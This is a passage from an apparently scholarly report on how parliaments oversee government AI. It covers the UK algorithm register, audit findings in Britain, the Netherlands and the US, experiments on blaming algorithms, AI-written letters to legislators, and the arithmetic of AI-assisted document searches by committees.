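Few citizens are likely to read the entries. Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* reports that members of the public wanted specialists to examine the information for them. The register therefore works like one of McCubbins and Schwartz's fire alarms, in that it gives journalists, campaigners and members' staff the facts they need to complain, but only if some of them read it.

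### From one entry to a committee question

The Public Sector Fraud Authority helps British departments prevent fraud. The OECD's page *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* describes one of the authority's tools, which uses language models to draft fraud risk assessments from a fixed set of documents. Outside teams that work with the authority can also use the tool.

A fraud risk assessment lists the ways in which people might cheat a public scheme, so that officials can design checks against them. The tool decides nothing about any individual. But if a draft left out a common trick and no official noticed, the scheme could open without a check against it, and the Public Accounts Committee might later want to know where the money went. The entry could help the committee as follows:

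1. A member of the committee's staff reads the entry and learns that software may have drafted some assessments.
2. The committee investigates a grant scheme that lost money to fraud, and asks the department's top official whether the scheme's assessment began as one of these drafts.
3. If it did, the committee asks for the draft and for the changes that officials made to it.
4. The committee compares them with the fraud that took place, and can see whether the software missed the risk or an official deleted it.

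Without the entry, the committee would have had little reason to ask the question in the second step. But the entry doesn't contain the answer, because it describes the tool and not the tool's part in a particular scheme. For that, the committee would need a list of the schemes that had used the tool, and the department would need to have kept the drafts. To help judge whether the officials' review was more than a formality, the committee would also want to know how often they had found a risk that the tool had missed.

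Entries can also go out of date. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, warns of "function creep", in which an organisation adopts a system for one task and then uses it for another. An entry that was accurate when the department published it could mislead a committee a year later.

### Counting the entries

In February 2023 the official register described only six systems in current use, according to *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023) by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. The charity launched its own register that month with 41 systems, and by October it had 55. The charity marks systems for which it knows of no data protection or equality assessment.

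The official register then grew quickly from 33 entries in January 2025. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports more than 70 by that May, and *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website, reports 125 by April 2026. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, an unofficial and undated collection, lists 136 entries from 73 public bodies.

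The official register is now more than twice as long as the charity's last count, but it isn't necessarily more complete. The charity's list includes police forces and local councils, which do not have to publish entries in the official register. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards include RentSense, which predicts which tenants in social housing are unlikely to pay their rent, among the automated systems that British government has used, but a council could use it without having to register it.

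A register lists the AI tools that public bodies disclose, which may be more or fewer than the tools they use. The law firm Burges Salmon points out in *How is AI being used in UK government* that the entries include pilots and tools that are not yet in use, which inflates the count. The count is too low wherever a body has claimed an exemption, overlooked a tool or not yet written the entry. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most of the benefits system, has six entries in Tesseract Academy's collection. That is the joint highest number for any body, but the register doesn't show how many systems the department uses.

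Spending records offer a partial check on the register. Mackenzie-Gray Scott counts more than 1,500 public contracts for AI, worth a reported £3.35 billion, while the register has 136 entries. The difference does not show how many systems are missing from the register, because one system may need several contracts and many contracts will be for things the register does not cover. But a committee could ask a department to match each of its AI contracts to an entry or explain why there is none.

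Australian agencies also use more AI than they disclose. A National Archives survey of 175 agencies in late 2025 found that 87 per cent used AI, according to the trade publication IDM's *Agencies Slow To Apply AI To Records Work*. Since February 2025, agencies covered by the government's AI policy have had to publish a statement about their use of AI. A year later, the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many of these statements were hard to find or contained little useful information.

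### The minister who had no total

In January 2026 a member of the British Parliament submitted a four-part written question that asked, among other things, how many AI tools central government was using. Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) reproduces the question and the reply that the minister, Ian Murray, gave almost four weeks later.

| What the member asked | What the minister answered |
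|---|---|
| How many AI tools are in live use? | No figure, because no compulsory reporting system counts them all |
| Which policy areas does the government's showcase AI programme cover? | A list, including health, justice, education and migration |
| What level of human oversight applies to decisions made with AI? | A description of the guidance available to departments |
| How does the government enforce the transparency standard? | Through controls on spending |

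The member got useful answers to the second and fourth parts. The answer about oversight describes the advice that officials receive rather than what they do, so it only appears useful.

Murray's first answer also conflicts with the Government Digital Service's claim that the entries published by December 2025 gave "a full picture" of central government services. Those entries covered only the tools that departments had identified by March 2025, and they left out arm's-length bodies, the agencies that carry out much of the government's work at some distance from ministers.

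Gaps can last because the standard is government policy, not law. Lord Clement-Jones had introduced a bill to create legal duties, but Jones told the Lords that the policy was sufficient. Under the spending controls, a team that requests money for a tool must promise to publish an entry before it receives any. This catches expensive new systems, but HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), the government's formal reply to the Public Accounts Committee, explains that officials check only digital spending above certain thresholds. A team that uses an AI feature in software it already has may never have to request money.

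Narrow questions probably work better than requests for a national total. A member could ask one department when it last tested a named system, what error rate it found, and how many entries it has withheld under each exemption. A department that tests its systems should have those figures, and a reply that it has none would also be informative. In Australia, a parliamentary committee used a question on notice, which a witness answers in writing after a hearing, to learn who advised the government on AI. The Parliament of Australia's *Policy and regulatory environment* cites the reply, which described a temporary group of 12 experts, so members knew whom to question next.

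### Reasons for withholding information

The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets a body withhold information that could endanger health and safety, hinder law enforcement, harm someone's commercial interests or help people to "game" a process. British ministers can refuse written questions on similar grounds, or because finding the answer would cost too much. Cost is an easier excuse when no central count exists.

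Commercial confidentiality protects suppliers that sell the same program to several customers, because a competitor could copy published code or undercut a published price. This is a fair reason to keep some details out of a public register, but a poor reason to withhold whether the department tested the program, what error rate it accepted and who approved the purchase, since those facts concern the department's own conduct. A parliament has as little reason as the court in *Bridges* to accept a manufacturer's assurance in place of those facts.

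A department has the most power to secure access for auditors and committees before it signs the contract, when it can make that access a condition of the sale. Committees can also agree to read sensitive papers in private. Mackenzie-Gray Scott adds that removing the legal barrier may not be enough, because even experts may be unable to draw a useful explanation from the technical details.

The argument that disclosure helps people game a system is stronger for some facts than for others. In December 2024 the *Guardian* reported on an internal assessment of a machine-learning system used to detect fraud in claims for Universal Credit advances. The assessment found that the system flagged people from some groups more often than others, including by age and nationality. The Public Law Project had obtained the document through a freedom of information request, but the department had removed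 the details of which groups were affected because it thought fraudsters could exploit them. A fraudster who learned the exact sum that triggers a check could claim slightly less, but she could not easily change her age. Withholding the age groups therefore prevents less fraud than withholding the sum, and it keeps legislators from judging whether the system is fair.

Security is harder for an outsider to assess. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that the government is still working out how to balance openness against cyber threats. An attacker might well benefit from knowing which version of a model a department runs, but members who are refused an answer on security grounds cannot tell whether the danger is real.

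### The auditors' survey and the committee's report

In March 2024, Britain's National Audit Office reported on the government's preparations for AI. Of the 87 public bodies it surveyed, 37 per cent had deployed AI and 70 per cent were piloting or planning it. It also found that few bodies were using the transparency standard. The survey relied on what each body knew about its own use of AI, and it came before most of the recent growth in government AI. It is therefore better evidence of how little the centre of government had organised than of how much AI is in use today.

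The Public Accounts Committee took up the report and questioned senior officials on 30 January 2025. Sarah Munby, then the top official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, conceded that "there's more to do on transparency", according to Computer Weekly's *DSIT permanent secretary says more AI transparency needed*. In March the committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) concluded that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk, citing the 33 entries in the register as evidence.

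Much of the report concerns older problems that affect AI. The government had classed 72 outdated computer systems as its highest risks, and 21 of them still had no money for repair or replacement. Poor access to good data was an obstacle for 62 per cent of the bodies surveyed. About half the digital jobs the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled, and the department admitted it relied too much on outside suppliers for technical work. These findings also matter for accountability, because a department with unreliable data and few specialists will struggle to explain a wrong decision to a committee.

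The Public Accounts Committee also doubted whether the science department had enough influence to make other departments comply. It asked for a letter on compliance with the transparency standard within six months, and suggested that every organisation describe its progress on AI in its annual report. These reports could give members a regular document about each body's AI, which they lack now and which the body would have to produce even if no one asked.

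### Full agreement and late delivery

The government agreed with every recommendation, although it set a target of January 2026 for the letter on transparency, ten months after the report rather than six. It also promised to publish entries by the end of 2025 for all the tools departments had identified by March. According to *Designing transparency for government AI*, it kept that promise.

Progress elsewhere was slower. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) summarises a May 2026 letter in which the department gave the committee revised dates for several recommendations.

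| Recommendation | Original target | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure what outdated systems cost | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Track the money meant for repairing them | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Explain how reforms will close the skills gap | March 2026 | Letter sent on 11 May |
| Set out how government will buy AI | January 2026 | September 2026 |
| Cover AI in annual reports | June 2026 | December 2026 |

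The target date for tracking repair money had already slipped once. PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025) reported a new target of May 2026. The department justified the delay by its plans for a stricter system to stop departments spending the money on other things. That may be a good reason, but the date moved again in May.

UK Parliament's *Use of AI in Government* (2024), the official page for the inquiry, lists an earlier letter from November 2025, and the department sent another on the skills gap in July 2026. The committee has been good at getting answers, since a senior official has had to explain missed dates in writing. But it cannot make the department meet the new dates, and a department can accept a recommendation and then postpone it repeatedly without ever having to defend a refusal.

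### What Dutch auditors found inside nine algorithms

The National Audit Office studied how the British government managed AI as a whole. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined individual systems in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). It chose algorithms that affected citizens or businesses and ranged from simple to complex, then checked each one against requirements covering management, the model and its data, privacy, ethics and computer security.

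Three of the nine met all the basic requirements. The other six had problems that included weak control over how well an algorithm worked, possible bias, and the risk of data leaks or unauthorised access. The police, for instance, did not check for bias in a system they used to predict where and when crimes were likely.

A member of parliament could have asked the responsible minister whether that system was biased. The police had not looked for bias, so the minister could have truthfully replied that they had no evidence of it. An auditor can ask to see the test and, with legal access and technical staff, can also inspect the list of people with access to a system, compare the documentation with the program, and run sample cases through it. A member has neither legal access nor technical staff, and usually has to judge an answer by how plausible it sounds.

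The audit cannot show how many Dutch government algorithms are faulty, because the auditors did not select the nine they examined at random. Its findings also apply only to the systems as they were in 2022, and a supplier can update a model soon after an audit ends.

For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Court of Audit surveyed 70 organisations and found 433 AI systems, of which only 5 per cent were in the public algorithm register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use. Some of the 433 were experiments, and no law required organisations to register them. Even so, this is far better evidence of the gap between use and disclosure than Britain has, because the auditors counted the systems without relying on the register. The count still depends on what organisations reported, so the true share registered may be lower.

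### American inventories

A presidential order in December 2020 required most US federal agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their uses of AI, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. The inventories do not cover the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, which Congress may have the most reason to question about their use of AI.

Many of the lists were inaccurate despite the legal duty. In December 2023 Congress's Government Accountability Office reviewed inventories from 20 agencies, which contained about 1,200 current and planned uses. Five agencies had given full information about every use, and the other 15 inventories had gaps or errors. An audit office can find such faults by comparing the entries with the instructions and questioning the agencies, but a congressional staff member who only downloaded the lists could not easily have known which to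 trust.

The same office's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) compared the inventories of 11 agencies. Their reported uses of AI rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and their reported uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. Better reporting may explain part of the increase, but probably not all of a ninefold rise in generative AI. This suggests that a yearly list can be badly out of date by the time a committee reads it.

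### Whether publication leads to consequences

Publishing an entry does not oblige anyone to act on it. Neither the Government Digital Service's timeline nor *Designing transparency for government AI* mentions a case where an entry's contents led to a system being withdrawn or the people who ran it being penalised.

Parliament has had more to say about missing entries. The Public Accounts Committee publicly criticised them in 2025, which is a mild sanction, and the number of entries nearly quadrupled over the next 15 months. The committee probably deserves some credit, but the government had already made the standard compulsory, and 14 entries had appeared in December 2024, before the committee's hearing. Refusing money to a team that will not promise an entry is a heavier sanction, but that power belongs to government officials, not Parliament.

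The more serious consequences have tended to come through the courts. In August 2020 the Home Office agreed to stop using a program that sorted visa applicants partly by nationality, after campaigners brought a legal challenge. Britain had no algorithm register then. An honest entry in one would have revealed the use of nationality without a lawsuit, but somebody would still have had to object to it.

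Some proposals would attach consequences to disclosure more directly. Mackenzie-Gray Scott suggests "sunset clauses", under which the approval of a high-risk system would expire after a set time. The department would then have to switch the system off unless it could justify it again. In Australia, the parliamentary public accounts committee has proposed a new committee that would report to Parliament every year on the federal government's AI. According to the Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations*, the government would also need the new committee's approval to change its rules for using AI. This would be an unusually strong power for a parliamentary committee.

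In March 2026 the Government Digital Service evaluated whether the British entries increased public understanding and trust. Trust is a poor measure for parliamentary purposes, because a well-written entry can reassure readers about a bad system. The number of entries that led to a question in Parliament, a correction or a withdrawal would better show whether the register helps anyone hold the government to account.

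## Experiments on blame, control and letters to legislators

A critical audit or an honest register entry does a minister little harm if voters don't care about it. In a parliamentary system, the governing majority usually protects its ministers, and fear of losing seats is one of the few things that can make it stop. If voters accepted "the computer did it" as an excuse, a minister would have less to fear from a question about a program's mistake than from a question about the same mistake by an official.

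Researchers have tested this excuse mainly with short invented stories, called vignettes. They give randomly chosen groups different versions, such as one where an official makes a mistake and one where software makes it, and compare how much blame each group assigns. In the more careful studies, researchers preregister their hypotheses and methods, which means recording them before analysing the data, so they cannot choose a hypothesis afterwards to fit the results.

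### Two experiments with opposite results

*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger experiments on blame, a preregistered study in which 2,483 people in the Netherlands judged discrimination in a public service. Participants held the public body just as responsible when an algorithm had discriminated as when a person had. They assigned more responsibility to a body that had developed the algorithm in-house than to one that had obtained it from outside.

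Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, found the opposite with 1,098 Chinese citizens. Participants blamed the government less for an administrative error if AI had made or assisted with the decision. They blamed it more after reading about how deserving the victims were.

The secondary results may matter more to parliaments than the disagreement. If buying software from a supplier reduces public blame, ministers have a political reason to outsource the systems most likely to cause trouble. A committee would then face the same difficulty as the members who asked about Horizon. The finding about victims suggests that a government can also protect itself by influencing what the public thinks of them, as Alan Tudge tried to do through the media during Robodebt.

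### Country, task or wording

Differences between the countries are an obvious explanation. Chinese citizens cannot vote out their national government and may expect different things from it. Many Dutch participants would have remembered the childcare allowance scandal, which brought down a cabinet and made discriminatory software a familiar subject.

But people in a European democracy can be lenient too. In Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), *Hiding Behind Machines*, 149 people at a German university solved logic puzzles. Each then chose whether another participant's pay would depend on the chooser's own answers or a delegate's. The delegate was a person for some participants and an equally accurate algorithm for others. The affected participant could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to €4. After a failure, choosers who had relied on the algorithm received about 44 cents more than those who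 had relied on themselves. Those who had relied on another person received only 10 cents more, which could easily be due to chance.

Unlike most studies of blame, this experiment used real money, but its evidence for an effect specific to machines is weak. Feier and colleagues compared delegating with not delegating within each group. A significant difference in one group and an insignificant one in the other do not prove that the two groups differ, especially with only about 75 people in each.

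The type of failure is at least as plausible an explanation. The Dutch participants judged discrimination, which most people consider a moral wrong, while the Chinese participants judged errors, which can look like bad luck. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) give some support to this explanation in *Blaming Humans and Machines*. In three studies with 1,153 people in total, participants blamed a system's developers and users more when the system gave an openly discriminatory reason for its decision, such as the person's race or gender. They did not blame the system itself more.

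Wording could also explain some of the difference. The Dutch study asked about responsibility and the Chinese one about blame, and a person can think a department is responsible for fixing a problem without thinking it is to blame. How a survey measures blame matters too. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes research by Joo in which people who saw an AI system as humanlike blamed it more and the humans involved less. When participants rated each party separately, however, the company received no less blame. A survey that makes people divide a fixed amount of blame between a minister and a machine will therefore tend to overstate how much blaming the machine reduces blame for the minister.

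These explanations are hard to separate because the two studies differ in all three respects. Researchers could test them by using the same stories in both countries, with discrimination in some and a plain error in others, and asking about both blame and responsibility. The stories should also include a minister. The Dutch participants judged a public body and the Chinese participants judged government authorities, so neither result shows whether people who are angry at a department are also angry at the minister who answers for it in parliament.

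Lima and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people hold someone responsible, as many demands for explainable AI assume. Simple explanations had no effect on how much participants blamed the system, its developers or its users. A committee still needs explanations to find out what went wrong, but the result suggests that a department's explanation won't make voters angrier unless it reveals something they consider unfair.

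### Following the program or overruling it

An official who works with a program may worry about how a decision will look later. If the program recommends detention and the official releases someone who then commits a crime, the record shows that the official went against the recommendation. Following the program's advice seems safer, because the official can point to it.

*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested whether the public reacts this way. Two samples of Americans (923 and 1,842 people) read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then killed a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others the judge followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

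Participants blamed the algorithm, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result. Compared with a judge who had decided alone, a judge who had followed the algorithm received more blame, by 9 per cent of the scale, and one who had rejected its advice received 6 per cent more. These increases were small, and they disappeared in a second experiment with a new sample. A partial explanation from the second experiment is that some people thought a judge who followed the algorithm had given up the duty to use their own judgement, and blamed the judge more for it.

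This is good news for accountability if officials know it. Ozer and colleagues cite Albright's study of bail in Kentucky, which found that a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50 per cent more likely in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expect some of the blame to fall on the recommendation. If so, they are changing their decisions to avoid a reaction that the public may not have. Feier and colleagues found no sign of this strategy in their laboratory, where participants delegated to the algorithm about as often as to a person. However, those participants had much less to lose than a judge.

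### Who should give the account, and who should receive it

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, asked who should explain a government's use of AI and to whom. They showed 978 people in China a story in which a social security office uses AI to calculate a welfare payment and staff confirm the amount. In each version, either the AI itself, its developers or the staff who operated it had to answer for the system to political leaders, experts or citizens. Each participant rated three versions for fairness, trust and acceptance on a seven-point scale.

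Participants trusted the arrangement most when the staff gave the account, about 0.3 points more than when the developers did. On average, trust was only 0.1 points higher when humans gave the account than when the AI system did. It was also about 0.1 points higher when citizens received the account than when political leaders did, and 0.2 points higher than when experts did. Differences this small would hardly justify redesigning an institution. Because nothing went wrong in their story, Wang and colleagues expect larger effects after a real failure, but they did not test this.

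Political leaders did about as well as citizens only when the developers had to answer to them. This is weak evidence for parliamentary hearings with AI companies, because the comparison was exploratory and "political leaders" in a Chinese survey are not an elected legislature with an opposition. The survey also left the minister off its list of possible account givers. A preference for hearing from the staff is compatible with ministerial responsibility if the staff supply the facts and the minister answers for them. It would be unfair for the staff also to take the blame for a system their superiors chose.

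### More trust and less control

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) studied what people think of AI that works well, rather than whom they blame after a failure. They treat adopting AI as delegation, like that from voters to parliament and from parliament to ministers, and identify three ways those who delegate could lose control. People may be unable to assess how the system decides, the government may become too dependent on it to stop using it, and citizens may be unable to contest its decisions.

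In their preregistered experiment, 1,198 people in the United Kingdom each read three stories, one each about taxes, welfare benefits and bail. Some stories described the work as officials do it now. Others described AI doing it and stressed its advantages, and some of these added a paragraph about one of the three risks. Participants then rated their trust in government and how strongly they felt that control over important decisions was slipping away.

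| Story | Average feeling of lost control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | 4.50 |
| The same, plus the risk of dependence | 5.43 |
| The same, plus decisions that are hard to contest | 5.36 |
| The same, plus decisions that are hard to assess | 5.43 |

The story about benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, even though it made people feel less in control. When a story mentioned a risk, trust was lower than with the story about officials. The share of people who felt a loss of control rose from 45 per cent with the story about officials to 82 per cent with the story that warned about dependence.

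Part of the gain in trust may come from the wording of the questions. One of the two statements that measured trust was that the government can be relied on to make "quick and good decisions", and participants had just read that AI would make the service more efficient. The large effects of the warnings are also hard to interpret, because the story about officials had no matching paragraph about lost files, backlogs or unexplained refusals. The effects could reflect a dislike of AI's risks or a dislike of bad news about government. The smaller loss of control, of 0.36 points, is more informative because it appeared when people had read only good news about AI.

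The order of these reactions could be awkward for a parliament. Wuttke and colleagues describe a possible "failure by success", in which early efficiency gains win public support and the problems become visible only after the government depends on the system. Members who ask about dependence at the start would be questioning something popular. By the time voters shared their concern, the department might no longer have the staff to do the work without AI. The experiment makes this sequence plausible but does not demonstrate it, because each participant answered in a single sitting rather than being followed over several years.

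The survey measures whether citizens feel in control, which matters to democratic legitimacy, but it does not measure whether members' oversight works. Citizens might feel powerless while a committee is questioning a department effectively, or feel content because they have never heard of a harmful system.

### Letters from a machine in 2020

Voters also affect parliament by writing to it. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators could tell real letters from ones written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. They describe the experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*.

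Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six subjects: guns, abortion and related rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Kreps and Kriner gave GPT-3 these letters as examples and had it write more. They then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 American state legislators, and counted the replies.

Legislators answered machine-written letters almost as often as letters written by people, with a gap of only 2 percentage points overall. The response rates were practically the same on guns and health care, but about 4 points lower for the machine-written letters on policing, taxes and reproductive rights. A few of these letters contained clear signs that a machine had written them, such as one that began with "Rebecca Johnson" introducing herself as a single father.

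Kreps and Kriner worried about astroturfing, in which a small group imitates a popular movement. In 2017 an American regulator received 21.7 million comments on internet rules, many from automated campaigns. Only 6 per cent were unique, which made the fraud easy to spot. A language model can word every letter differently, which removes that clue.

The experiment shows that offices answered such letters, but it does not show that anyone believed or acted on them, since a reply may be a standard text that an assistant sends to every correspondent. The experiment also used a model that is now obsolete. Current models rarely make mistakes as crude as the single father called Rebecca, so the result probably understates how hard it would be to recognise a machine-written letter now.

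### What members' offices receive now

In Britain, the more immediate difficulty has been real constituents who use chatbots. Hollie Wickens, a caseworker for a Labour member of parliament, says that half of her office's emails now involve AI, according to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), which relays a report in the *Guardian*. She finds them denser and harder to untangle than the letters she used to handle. Deborah Evans, who heads an association of council lawyers, estimates that a typical complaint to a council has grown from two pages to about twenty, often citing laws that apply in another country or do not exist.

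These are estimates by people who read a lot of mail, not measurements. Staff recognise AI by its length, bullet points and stock phrases, so they may miss a short, well-written letter from a chatbot and suspect a long-winded person who wrote without help. Software can misjudge authorship too. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025), a detector classed 53 per cent of petitions as AI-written after a platform introduced an AI writing tool, but also 9 per cent of those from before. Some of the earlier petitioners may have used another chatbot. Even so, an office that deleted whatever a detector flagged would probably lose some letters that people wrote themselves, and would certainly lose real grievances that people had asked a chatbot to put into words.

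Letters written with AI could strengthen or weaken accountability. A claimant who writes poorly can now send her member a fluent complaint, which opens what McCubbins and Schwartz call fire-alarm oversight to people who could not use it before. But a caseworker who might have noticed that four short letters described the same fault now has to find it in four long ones, each with its own legal argument. Ministers can already easily treat letters as isolated cases, as the childcare allowance scandal showed.

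Better writing may also lose its value when everyone has it. On the petition platform, raters judged a sample of 417 petitions and found that those from the period with the AI tool were better written and more persuasive on average. Better-written petitions had tended to achieve more before the tool arrived, but results did not improve with the tool. The comparison with letters to members is loose, because petitioners ask strangers for support while constituents ask a member for help. Still, the finding suggests that a member's office should look for something other than polish, such as dates, documents and a clear account of what happened.

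The staff of Graeme Downie, another Labour member, no longer answer letters that a campaign website generates for the sender, because they want to keep their time for individual constituents, according to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*. This is sensible as long as the office still counts the letters, since the people who send them may share a real concern.

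An American legislator's blog post, *Arguing with the machine*, describes a different problem, in which a constituent feeds each answer to a chatbot and sends back its rebuttal. The legislator concedes that some of the questions are fair, but objects to becoming the "unpaid debate partner" of somebody's software. Conscientious members are the most exposed because they keep replying.

### When the member's reply is written by AI

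Members can also use AI to answer constituents' letters. Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch compared constituents' trust in a standard reply, a personalised reply that a person had written with AI, and one that AI had written alone. They told only some participants that AI was involved. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* reports that trust increased because AI made replies more personal and responsive. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, draws a more cautious lesson from Kreps's experiments, stressing disclosure and human responsibility for the replies.

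Standard replies are easy to improve on. A constituent who writes about a refused benefit and receives a paragraph about the member's commitment to welfare has good reason to distrust it. A personal answer is better if somebody has looked into the case. But a personal letter could raise trust even if nobody had contacted the department, and the constituent would see no difference. Research on replies should therefore record whether the problem was solved as well as how the letter made people feel.

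Disclosing the use of AI can weaken a message, but hiding it may do more harm. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people on public health messages, found that readers who knew from the start that AI had written a message believed it less and remembered 17 per cent less of it, but did not think less of the institution. Readers who learned of the AI only afterwards lost trust in the institution itself. A member of parliament depends on personal trust for longer than a single letter, which is a reason to disclose the use of AI.

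Disclosure has less effect on whether readers are persuaded. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, surveyed 1,601 Americans and found that labelled policy messages changed people's views as much as unlabelled ones. This need not contradict the health study, since a reader can think less of a message and still accept its argument. Legislators who received labelled campaign letters would therefore know how the letters were made, but might find them just as persuasive.

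### From survey answers to sanctions

Participants in a vignette experiment all read the same facts and then give a verdict, whereas in a real scandal people argue about the facts for years. The minister's party defends the minister, the opposition attacks, journalists find a victim, and a committee recalls a witness whose testimony the documents contradict. Voters hear much of this from politicians they already support or dislike. An excuse that persuades survey respondents may fail after a week of such questioning, or it may succeed because a loyal newspaper repeats it.

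Feier and colleagues mention a case in which blaming an algorithm failed. After the airline Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, passengers noticed that Lufthansa's fares had risen sharply. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system, which did little to calm the public. The head of Germany's competition authority, which investigated the fares, replied that companies cannot hide behind algorithms. Participants in experiments usually hear the excuse without any such reply.

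Public anger also has to affect an election or prompt the legislature to act before a minister faces consequences. Ozer and colleagues asked people whether they would vote for the judge in their story, and the algorithm made no difference to the answers. The German students could impose a real but trivial sanction by taking money from one another. Mark Rutte's election win after the childcare allowance scandal shows that a party can stay in power even after a heavily publicised failure.

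None of these experiments measures whether a legislature punishes anyone. Kreps and Kriner studied real legislators but counted their replies to letters about policy. A closer test would give members of several parliaments a file about wrongly refused benefits. The files would be identical, except that an official made the mistake in half of them and a computer program made it in the other half. Each member would then decide whether to table a question, summon the minister, cut the programme's budget or do nothing. Researchers could also vary whether the minister belonged to the member's own party, which might well matter more than whether a person or a program made the mistake.

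Hypothetical choices by members would still be weaker evidence than real ones, but a field experiment would be hard to justify. Researchers would have to send offices invented complaints about failures that never happened, and staff already struggling with long emails would spend time on them that real constituents need. Using real complaints would avoid this deception. With the constituents' consent, researchers could follow matched cases from the first letter to the department's answer, and record which ones led a member to question a minister and whether anything changed as a result.

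## Parliaments' own use of AI and their capacity to oversee it

Parliamentary committees have long received more documents than their staff can read, and in the Dutch and Australian benefits scandals the most revealing documents lay in government files for years. Software that reads quickly could help committees, but also ministries, which already have far more money, staff and data.

### Making a large record readable

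When an American agency writes a regulation, it compiles a rulemaking record of the studies it used, the public's comments and its own reasons. A congressional committee can ask for the record but seldom has anyone with time to read it all. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) gives the example of a recent change to the American limit on fine particles in the air. It took three years to change one number, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble.

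Caputo, a legal scholar, calls the underlying problem the "capability-accountability trap". Governments need experts to manage complicated technology, but courts, legislators and the public find expert decisions hard to follow. American law responded by making agencies keep records, give reasons and disclose information. Each requirement made some decisions easier to check, but together they made the system harder to understand.

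AI might offer a way out because it makes reading cheaper. Applied to the air-quality rule, the idea could work like this:

1. Committee staff load the record into a search system and ask for every comment that cites research on children's lungs.
2. The system groups near-identical comments and lists the studies they cite.
3. Staff ask where the agency responded to each study. The system shows the passage or reports that it found none.
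4. Staff read the passages themselves and look for responses that the system missed.
5. The committee asks the head of the agency about a study that received no response.

Sorting the comments by hand could occupy a small staff for months.

Caputo also wants agencies to document their own AI. The federal government reported 3,611 uses of AI in its 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Under the proposal, each system that contributed to a decision would have a "Model and System Dossier" describing its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. If an update effectively changed a rule, the agency would have to follow a procedure for changing that rule. Judges would defer to agencies that had audited their AI against set standards. Such a dossier would fill a gap in Britain's algorithm register, whose entries describe a tool but not its part in a particular decision.

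Nobody has yet tried this legal proposal. Caputo thinks the basic version could run on current systems after testing in each field. Software that could check whether an agency's reasoning was correct is a more distant possibility.

Caputo treats understanding as a precondition for accountability. Legislators must also want to investigate. AI would reduce the time needed for the routine oversight that McCubbins and Schwartz call "police patrols", but it would not make voters care about that oversight, and a majority that protects its ministers can decline to search. Opposition members and persistent individuals such as Pieter Omtzigt in the Netherlands would probably benefit most, because they have a motive to look but few staff.

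### An invented search of 5,000 files

Suppose a department gives a committee 5,000 files on a benefits scheme, of which 50 are relevant to the inquiry. The committee's software finds 90 per cent of the relevant files and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any search of this kind:

- Relevant files found: 90 per cent of 50, or 45.
- Files wrongly flagged: 5 per cent of 4,950, or about 248.
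- Files that staff must read: 45 + 248 = 293.
- Relevant files missed: 5.

The software cuts the reading by 94 per cent. At ten minutes a file, one person would need 833 hours, or about five months of work, to read the full set and 49 hours to read the flagged files.

But fewer than one in six flagged files is relevant, because irrelevant files so outnumber relevant ones that even a low error rate produces many false alarms. A member who challenged a minister over a flagged file without reading it would usually be relying on an irrelevant one.

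The five missed files are a more serious problem, because they are among some 4,700 that nobody plans to open. If staff checked a random 300 of those, they would have only about a 28 per cent chance of finding any of the five. Staff could set the software to flag more files. If it then found 49 relevant files but wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the irrelevant ones, staff would have to read 1,039 files and would miss only one that was relevant.

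In practice, software is unlikely to miss files at random. It is more likely to overlook a file with unusual wording, and people who want to hide something may choose such wording deliberately. In the Robodebt files, a search for "averaging" would have found the early drafts of the budget proposal but not the final version, from which officials had removed the word. Software also cannot find files that the department withheld.

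### What parliaments report about their own use

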